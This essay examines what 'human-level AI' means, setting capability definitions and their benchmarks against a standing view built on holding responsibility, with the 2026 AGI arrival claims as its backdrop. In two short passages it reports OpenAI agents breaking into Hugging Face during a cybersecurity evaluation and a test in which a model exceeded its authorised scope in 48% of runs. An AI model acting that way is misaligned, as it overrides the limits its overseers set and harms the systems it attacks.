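# What "human-level AI" means: doing the tasks or holding the responsibility

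## What people mean when they call an AI "human-level"

Human-level AI is AI that matches people in some stated respect, but writers disagree about which respect counts. The phrase overlaps with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common label for AI that reaches the human level across a broad range of work or cognition. AGI has no agreed definition either. Most definitions in use are capability definitions, which a system meets by performing specified tasks at a specified human standard. To meet a standing definition, a system must be able to hold the responsibility that a person in the role holds. Standing is the recognised legal or social position that lets someone sign, decide, hold office and answer for the results.

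People who care about responsibility seem to use it less often to define human-level AI than to limit how AI is deployed. They would let the machine do the work but keep a person answerable for it. So someone can consistently believe that human-level AI exists and that no AI should hold a responsible post. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, came close to saying both in a single interview in September 2026. That same month, he and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived.

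### The arrival claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Asked at the press briefing whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, Greg Brockman answered, "I think it might be about this model," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He closed the briefing by welcoming the reporters to the AGI era. He also told them that readers could decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, then added, "I think we're there," a remark that The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes from the Washington Post.

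Brockman spoke more loosely about AGI in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called it an "almost blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about what people will accept as AGI, and it can come true even if no two of them have the same threshold in mind.

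On 6 September, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and that OpenAI's official account had not used the term at the launch. The article concedes that none of this makes Huang wrong. A bigger difficulty is that he had used "AGI" to mean other things earlier in the year. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, but Fridman had proposed an unusual test, which Fortune (2026) described as whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. By Nvidia's August earnings call, TechSpot reported, Huang was calling the milestone senseless and saying that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. These are very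 different standards, and his September post mentioned neither.

The AGI Society, a research body with its own conference and journal, examined both claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (10 September 2026). It observed that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. The society therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, to a ten-task challenge by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count eight successes as strong evidence of generality. Astra had done well on several recent benchmarks, but nobody had evaluated it directly on other proposed dimensions. For the imitation game, the society had to rely on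 evidence from earlier GPT models.

Accounts differ on whether Brockman had a definition in mind. The Next Web's article on Huang reports that Brockman used the phrase "systems generally smarter than humans" and attributes it to OpenAI's charter. But the charter's wording, as the Australian magazine Information Age quotes it, is "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the "smarter" version is a separate OpenAI formula. Brockman uses neither in the remarks that reporters quoted from the briefing, so the AGI Society's reading looks safer. A system could also meet the "smarter" formula without meeting the charter's. It might beat nearly everyone at reasoning and still be unable to do most paid work, because so much of that work happens away from a screen.

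Researchers were mostly sceptical of the claims, though for different reasons. Shane Legg, the Google DeepMind co-founder who helped popularise the term AGI, thought the announcement premature. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the Financial Times, he doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own standard. DeepMind's standard is higher, requiring an AI to have all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. The Decoder described a test that Legg has proposed for such claims. The system must pass all the cognitive tasks that people typically manage, and then teams of testers with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point.

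Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His objection assumes a definition that a system fails if it has even one such gap. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticised the definitions themselves. She asked which humans "smarter than humans" refers to, and smarter at what. She also complained that the economic formula favours productivity over other kinds of value, and she listed responsibility among the things it leaves out. Nobody in the September argument came closer to asking for standing, though she was criticising a definition and did not propose her own.

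Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester reported this reply, but its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepts that AGI has arrived and accuses the independent critics of shifting the standard towards superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the human level. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" before Brockman's briefing, while allowing that it was "sort of" here.

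By November the argument had moved on to superintelligence. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) noted that his post identified no model and gave no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) recorded the exchange, in which one user retorted that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training. Even if the proof holds up, it won't settle the dispute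 between Musk and LeCun, because they disagree about which human abilities should count, not about the mathematics.

### The choices inside the phrase

AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, had sorted out many of these disagreements more than a decade earlier. Its page on human-level AI first defines the term roughly, as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do, and then discusses how to make that definition precise.

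Definitions of human-level AI differ in which human traits a system has to reproduce. Many require the skills that earn money, some require only a much narrower ability, such as doing AI research, and hardly any require the machine to look like a person. LeCun's list includes driving and household dexterity. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, leaves out the physical world. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, his One Useful Thing review of a model newer than Astra, he defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do with a computer. Even by that measure, he found the model only "almost" AGI, or "jagged", because it still fell well behind people on parts of many tasks.

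The term "human-level" also leaves open whether cost matters, such as whether an AI that reproduces a person's work for ten billion dollars a year qualifies. AI Impacts thinks both answers are useful. Someone who wants to know how the public will react to such a machine, or whether it might acquire resources illicitly, should care whether it exists at any price, while someone interested in jobs or economic growth should care whether it costs no more than a worker. The delay between the first such machine and one as cheap as a worker might be short, since few applications at the time of writing cost more than ten times as much as a person to run. But an early system might also be far slower than a person, and AI Impacts declined to estimate the delay.

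A definition of human-level AI must also specify how well and how completely a machine has to reproduce what people do. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace every hairdresser while giving slightly worse haircuts at a much lower price. If slightly worse means "not human-level", then every hairdresser could be out of work before human-level AI arrives. Requiring only that buyers prefer the machine's product sets the standard too low, because buyers already prefer the output of many machines, and a company may pay more for a microscope than for a worker. The usual solution is to require the machine to be at least as good as a person at each relevant skill. But AI Impacts points out that skills improve at different rates, so the first machine to reach human level on its weakest skill will be far above human level on many of the others.

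Requiring completeness also causes trouble if a few diners insist on a human waiter. AI Impacts says this shouldn't stop anyone from calling the machines human-level, since such a small remainder makes little difference. That seems right for waiters, but the answer is less clear when a licensing authority refuses to let machines do any of the work.

The last choice is whether the system must already have been built and whether people must be able to buy it, and if so, in what quantity and at what price. This issue arose in September when, within days of the arrival claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and attributed it to an internal model more capable than Astra. The AGI Society treated the proof, then still awaiting independent scrutiny, as evidence about what OpenAI was developing, not about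 Astra. Astra itself reached customers with its most advanced cyber abilities blocked, so whether AI can do a security specialist's job depends on whether the question is about the model OpenAI has or the one it sells.

### The engineer's seal

Those choices all concern the work and the terms on which a machine supplies it, while standing concerns the worker's position. A hypothetical case shows how much the two can differ.

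Suppose a town needs structural drawings for the roof of a new school, and an AI system produces a set. Experienced reviewers, who don't know which drawings came from the AI, judge them as good as a licensed engineer's. However, the town's building office accepts only drawings sealed by a licensed engineer, who, unlike the AI, could lose her licence if the roof fails.

Drawing the roof is a task, meaning work whose result somebody can check. Structural engineering is an occupation, which combines many tasks with the duties of a role. The engineer also visits the site, argues with the architect about a column and explains her assumptions to the inspector. Doing the task well doesn't show that one can do the occupation well. Mollick makes the same distinction when he says his definition of AGI excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

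Whether a machine could do the work (feasibility) is a separate question from whether anyone lets it (adoption). For example, Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to fill the first issues. Mollick then stopped it because he worried that it would take people's money without giving them something of quality in return. His decision halted adoption and also left the feasibility question open, since nobody found out whether the model could have run the business.

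The seal is a form of sign-off, in which a named party formally approves work and takes responsibility for it. Work can be good without sign-off. Fable also wrote Mollick a 182-page economics paper that he thought was close to a real contribution, but no human, including Mollick, had fully checked the results, so nobody could vouch for it yet.

Once the engineer has sealed the drawings, she is accountable for them, which means she has to explain her conduct to others who can impose consequences, in this case the licensing board. Liability, a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, is only one form of accountability. The board might reprimand her for careless records even if the roof is sound and she owes nobody money.

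Legal personality is the capacity to have rights and duties in one's own name. Companies have it as well as people, which is why the town can sue the engineer's firm. The AI in the example doesn't have it, so if its drawings cause harm, the town has to pursue whoever sealed them, ran the system or sold it. Legal personality isn't enough to seal drawings, though. The engineer's firm has it, but the building office would still reject the firm's drawings if no licensed individual had sealed them.

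The system is a human-level structural draughtsman under a capability definition that names this task and this standard. It isn't one under a standing definition, because it can't take responsibility for the drawings or lose anything if they are wrong, and better drawings would not change that. Conversely, a licensed engineer whose drawings have become worse than the machine's falls short of the capability standard but keeps her standing until the board takes it away.

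A machine could easily apply an engineer's seal, but it lacks the recognition that makes the seal count. A defender of capability definitions could still call sealing one more task that the machine must do to match the engineer. However, at least one well-known capability definition deliberately excludes such recognition. In two surveys quoted by AI Impacts, AI researchers were told to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The authority to seal engineering work seems similar enough to jury eligibility that this definition would probably exclude it too.

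Brockman's interview shows that one person can hold both ideas. He described how engineers designing OpenAI's own chip, with a month left before a deadline, let a model keep optimising, relied on verification to show that the design was correct, and read the changes only afterwards. He was comfortable with that, given enough guardrails. But he also said that people must understand the systems they create and feel accountable for them, and that human oversight and control should last "forever". Applied to the school roof, his position would let the machine do the drawing and leave the seal with the engineer, and he could still use the word AGI.

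## The view that human-level means performing the tasks

Anyone who holds a capability definition will say that the building office's refusal of the AI's drawings of the school roof is evidence about the office's rules, not about the AI. One of the fullest statements of this view is Google DeepMind's *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It reviews nine earlier accounts of AGI and draws six principles from them. Two of these are that a definition should concern what a system can accomplish, whatever process it uses, and that a system qualifies once it has shown it can do the tasks, even if nobody ever deploys it.

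Morris and colleagues prefer to judge AI by what it accomplishes rather than by the processes behind it, because people can observe accomplishments. Researchers have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine, but they can check whether a proof holds or a program runs. Like Turing, Morris and colleagues find it interesting to ask whether machines think, but they treat this as separate from the question of what machines can do. They consider the second question easier to answer by measurement and more important for judging a system's impact.

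Task-based definitions leave out deployment because law, ethics or custom can keep a capable AI from being used. Suppose a state legislature voted to let AI seal structural drawings. The AI's drawings would be no better the next day, so it would be odd to say that the vote had made it human-level, and odder still to say that it was human-level only in that state.

The view also suits people who worry about what AI might do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that studies how well AI systems act on their own, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents had no standing and didn't need any to carry it out. Such attacks are a good reason to measure abilities, but a weaker reason to treat the human level as the threshold, since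 a system can be dangerous long before it matches people in every area. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by naming other kinds of AI that might arrive before or after AGI, such as one that can engineer a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

A capability definition is only as clear as its list of tasks, and people have chosen very different tasks. Some test a broad range of mental abilities. Others test how efficiently a system learns something new, how long a task it can finish, or how well it does samples of paid work.

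### Profiles of mental abilities

Morris and colleagues sort AI systems on a grid. One axis is generality, which separates narrow systems from those able to do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other is performance. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, and a "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults. The next two levels begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the highest requires outperforming everyone. A chess program can be both superhuman and narrow. A system counts as Competent AGI if it reaches at least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. They think this level best fits most earlier definitions of AGI. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals at Emerging AGI, because these models were Competent only at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code. They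 called the placements approximate because there was no standard set of tasks to test against.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery covers ten abilities, including general knowledge, hearing and speed, each worth 10 points out of 100.

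GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 7 points for reasoning about unfamiliar problems. It got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what one learns from recent experience. One sample task is to summarise the ending of a draft novel that the user shared the day before. These scores are now old, but Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed GPT-5's 57% as its most recent result in August 2026, so Brockman and Huang had no score from this battery to cite when they made their claims about Astra in September.

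Adding up the points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to this. With a geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, a single zero would make the whole result zero, so GPT-5 would get 0% instead of 57%. But GPT-4 would get 0% too, and the measure would miss all the progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their total can mislead. They write that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

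The word "human" also means something different in each scheme. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's English prose with that of people fluent in English. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard, and they explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every ability tested, rather than someone with a college degree. Their sample questions include an integral and the use of contrapposto in classical sculpture, and presumably few graduates could answer both.

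DeepMind's follow-up to the grid, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), sets a lower bar. It proposes a new list of ten mental faculties and would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The change matters a lot for specialised skills. Many adults have forgotten calculus or never learned it, so a system that can do a few easy integrals might beat the median adult while ranking near the bottom among people who use calculus.

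One of the profiles that Burnell and colleagues consider is a system that scores above the adult median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would do so (one half to the tenth power). Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share must be a good deal higher, but it is probably still well below half, which would make such a system more evenly able than most adults.

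Nobody can yet apply this scheme fully. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical systems and report large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking).

### Learning something new

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He rejects skill itself as the measure because a developer can produce a high level of skill at a known task by training a system on enough examples, as happened with the board game Go. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) accordingly defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

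The benchmark of that name consists of 135 simple games, most of them private. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a handful of controls, but gets no instructions and has to work out the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine tricks the player should have learned earlier.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level, the foundation divides the human baseline *h* by the AI's own number of actions *a*, and squares the result:

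score = (*h* / *a*)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An AI that beats the baseline can score slightly above 100%, up to a cap. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. Only moves in the game count. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system can therefore compute for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score.

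In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the game.

The two harnesses differed in what Astra could carry from one request to the next. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the visible notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its private reasoning, and the software condensed the record of a long game instead of cutting it off.

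OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. For Astra, memory evidently made more difference than extra reasoning did. It scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

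ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that are open to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, although they admit that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

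The 99.9% score seems the better guide to how well Astra can perform for its users on games like these, since they can use the same memory features. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage, like much of the press, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

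*VISTA* (2026) reports that the human testers were 486 members of the public, not selected for special skill, who had at most 30 minutes for each game. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation could include it if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore about the group, and for some games most of the individual testers may have failed.

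The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described an even stricter baseline at launch, the second-best of ten players. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games. If that is right, even Astra's lower score, which is well below the baseline, probably beats the average tester. The comparison is rough because Astra's score comes from a harder set of games and OpenAI has an interest in the estimate. Still, whether a system counts as human-level can depend on whether it is compared with the average person who tried or the median person who succeeded.

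With the Provider Adapter, Astra passes on either reading. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. But the 62.7% run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. A system might also improve at such games without improving much at learning in general. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, nearly four times the previous record, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* pointed out that Anthropic had developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning,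 Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

It is also unclear which ability the games test. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes success mainly to perception, not planning. The foundation had concluded that perception wasn't the obstacle, because researchers' hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, so the model could evidently read the grid. With the same harness, the model still scored 0% on a different game.

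Tests of this kind don't stay difficult for long. Stanford HAI's annual AI Index (2026) found that systems now reach the top of benchmarks within months, when the designers had expected them to stay difficult for years. The foundation plans to keep replacing its own tests because it thinks the gap between AI and people keeps changing. The definition has stayed the same, though to a sceptic the new tests may look like a change of standard whenever a machine meets the old one. Since the definition refers to *any* skill a human can acquire, no single set of games could establish that a system meets it.

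### The length of the task

METR measures how long a task an AI system can complete, where the length is the time that a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, set out the method. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long skilled people take to complete them. It then has the AI attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

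P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *H* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β describes how sharply the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% time horizon. When a task takes a person exactly *H*, the exponent is zero, so the AI's chance of success is one half.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about 12 hours, and in May METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

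A horizon of 12 hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks like those in METR's suite that take people 12 hours, though it may finish them far sooner. The suite covers only certain kinds of work, mostly with clear criteria for success, so the figure doesn't show that the model can do half of everything that takes people 12 hours. A 50% success rate is also lower than most employers would accept from a person.

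METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks well beyond that length, which the model usually fails. If the model completes most of the longest tasks in the suite, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few results at its far end, so adding one or two tasks could move it by many hours. Longer tasks could fix this, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

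METR's time horizons also depend on which people it times. Its testers are skilled but usually new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the people who maintained a code repository, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve the same issues. A problem that takes a contractor five hours might take a maintainer less than an hour. So a company that wants to know whether an AI could replace an experienced employee should expect a much shorter horizon than the published one.

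### Samples of paid work

Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed a direct test of human-level AI in 2005. To pass his employment test, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines could perform acceptably. The AGI Society includes the employment test among the tests it set beside Astra. OpenAI's charter uses a related standard, and two survey terms extend the idea further, HLMI to every task and FAOL to every occupation.

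Nilsson's test covers whole jobs, including physical ones, so it is much harder to pass than any test of knowledge or reasoning. It would also be very expensive to run. Two recent benchmarks instead sample paid work that people do on computers.

OpenAI built the first of these tests, *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), which covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks usually come with files to work from. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 led at launch, with work that graders judged as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025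 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

Results on the Remote Labor Index are very different. For the paper of that name, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including architectural plans, video animation and game development. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. At launch in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The failures included unusable files, half-finished work and results well below a professional standard. The systems tested at launch predate Astra by about a year, so their scores don't show how Astra would do.

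These benchmarks resemble a job much more closely than a maths problem does, but a good score on them still may not predict success in a job. In GDPval, somebody has already decided what needs doing, written it down and gathered the files, and the model delivers its work once. An employee often has to discover what the client wants, notice that the brief is wrong or revise a draft after colleagues have disagreed about it. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise write that the score from their ability profile isn't a direct predictor of automation. Burnell and colleagues, who also designed an ability profile, say that cognitive tests can't replace trials of a system in the setting where people will use it. They cite GDPval and the Remote Labor Index as the kind of work needed to predict economic effects.

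A worker's habits matter as well as their abilities. Burnell and colleagues use the term "propensities" for what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. OpenAI reports 0% for Astra on the same test, but the company was evaluating its own product. An employer would surely want to know about such a tendency before giving the system access to anything, and a test that scores only the finished work might never detect it.

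This objection limits what a test score can show, but it doesn't refute capability definitions. A defender can reply that noticing a bad brief and staying within one's authority are abilities or habits that researchers can also test. The list of tasks just has to be longer than those in existing benchmarks.

### One system, several verdicts

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but it is one of the few with published results on most of these measures.

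| Measure | Human comparator | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues' battery | A well-educated adult, proficient at everything tested | 57% |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Skilled people, usually new to the project | 214 minutes, before the March correction |
| GDPval | Professionals with long experience | As good as the expert or better in 38.8% of comparisons |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers who had completed the same projects | 1.7% of projects |

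GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both meant to sample paid work and compare the AI with professionals, but their results are surprisingly different. If the standard is equalling an expert half the time, OpenAI's models passed GDPval by December 2025, while no system came near that on the Remote Labor Index when it launched. GDPval concentrates on documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas the Remote Labor Index has longer projects and many more that involve images, video or three-dimensional design, so an accountant and an animator could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

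Astra's results are just as uneven. The AGI Society lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra beats the human baseline if it can use OpenAI's memory features. Hendrycks and colleagues might give it little credit for those features, because they describe very long contexts as a workaround that hides a lack of long-term memory. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra, so it is unclear how the model would do on the company's own sample of paid work.

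Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined such conflicts more formally by checking one claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held only under the definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on DeepMind's grid, psychological testing and learning efficiency, and could not be settled under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, and newer models might change some of the results. But he seems right that the definitions conflict because they measure different quantities, so better evidence about AI won't necessarily make them agree.

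People can also change measures without saying so. Forrester's complaint about shifting standards is partly about Marcus, who helped Hendrycks and others write a definition of AGI but argued from his own list of ten challenges when Huang made his claim. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't help Huang much, because he had no score on the earlier definition either.

### The argument that general intelligence is already here

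In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in a Nature commentary that, by reasonable standards, AI systems already have general intelligence. They wouldn't be troubled by the conflicting verdicts. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, published by Daily Nous, explains that they accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think people can recognise clear cases without one, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

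Their main argument is that fairness requires judging AI the way people judge one another, by conversation, behaviour and success at solving problems. Nobody looks inside another person's head to check for real understanding, and no single test settles the matter. Current models can pass for people in conversation and perform comparably to human experts in some fields, which is already more evidence than people require of one another.

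The paper starts from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. The most important reply came from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the comments at Daily Nous. He says that an enormous look-up table could, in principle, store a suitable response to everything that anyone might type, and so pass every typed test without having any intelligence.

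Maudlin also rejects the charge of unfairness. When people infer intelligence from someone's behaviour, they already know that a human brain produced it, in roughly the way their own brains would. They know that an AI came about very differently, and ignoring this would mean throwing away evidence. He compares this to a shopper who can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if they know that many people have been making convincing imitations.

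Maudlin's reply works against inferring intelligence from performance, but it is a much weaker objection to a definition like that of Morris and colleagues, which deliberately ignores the process behind the performance. If a giant table could do the tasks, they could call it human-level without deciding whether it is intelligent, and its effects on the world would be the same either way. But Maudlin is right that a system's origins are evidence. This matters even to someone who cares only about performance, because nobody can test a system on every task and people have to guess how it will do on the rest. Knowing that a model trained on thousands of puzzles like the ones it solved should make them less confident that it can solve an unfamiliar one.

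The commentary also conflicts with Chollet's definition. It answers the objection that AI needs far more data than a child does by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but the fast learner would probably do better at a game new to both players, and many jobs keep presenting people with something new. Elisa Freschi, another commenter, thought the gap between a baby's data and a model's was far too large for the analogy to hold.

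Daniel Story points out that the authors treat the body inconsistently. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics point out that some human cognitive tasks involve movement, they call requiring movement an anthropocentric bias. Story says their own definition was already anthropocentric. Morris and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding physical tasks from the start.

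The authors are more cautious about autonomy. They concede that current language models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when consulted. Will Conner replied that a generally intelligent system may well need to form new goals when its situation changes, and that the authors had hardly argued against this. Astra partly met this objection on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to work out what winning meant in each game. However, ARC Prize's standard instructions had told it that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win.

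The paper adds that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but isn't part of intelligence. So by the paper's definition, a system could be generally intelligent even if no one could hold it responsible for its answers.

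## The view that human-level means being able to hold responsibility

Chen, Danks and their co-authors were defining intelligence, so they could set responsibility aside. The town with the school roof has to consider it, because the town needs someone to produce the drawings and someone to answer for them. On the standing view, an AI is not human-level until it can do both.

### The role argument

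The case for this view has four steps:

1. Organisations employ people to fill roles.
2. A role includes answering for results as well as producing them.
3. A system that can't answer for its results therefore fills only part of the role.
4. So a system whose output equals a person's is not yet human-level in the sense that matters to an employer, a client or a court.

The first step describes most employment, though companies also buy finished results, such as a logo or a translated manual, without caring much who made them. The second is much truer of some jobs than of others. A dishwasher is responsible for little more than whether the plates are clean, while a hospital pharmacist is responsible for every prescription she approves. The argument is much stronger for pharmacists than for dishwashers, so anyone who accepts it would have to judge separately for each role whether an AI is human-level.

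The third step is harder to dispute, but firms can get around it by reorganizing the roles. A firm with ten engineers, each responsible for her own drawings, could have an AI do all the drawing and keep two engineers to check and seal the results. Eight engineers would lose their jobs even though the AI had filled none of the ten roles. A defender of the standing view can reply that the two remaining engineers now hold all the responsibility that ten used to share, so the AI has replaced a lot of labour without taking over anyone's position. Both descriptions are correct, but the first is more useful for forecasting unemployment, and the second is more useful to a lawyer for the school, who needs to know who is responsible for the drawings.

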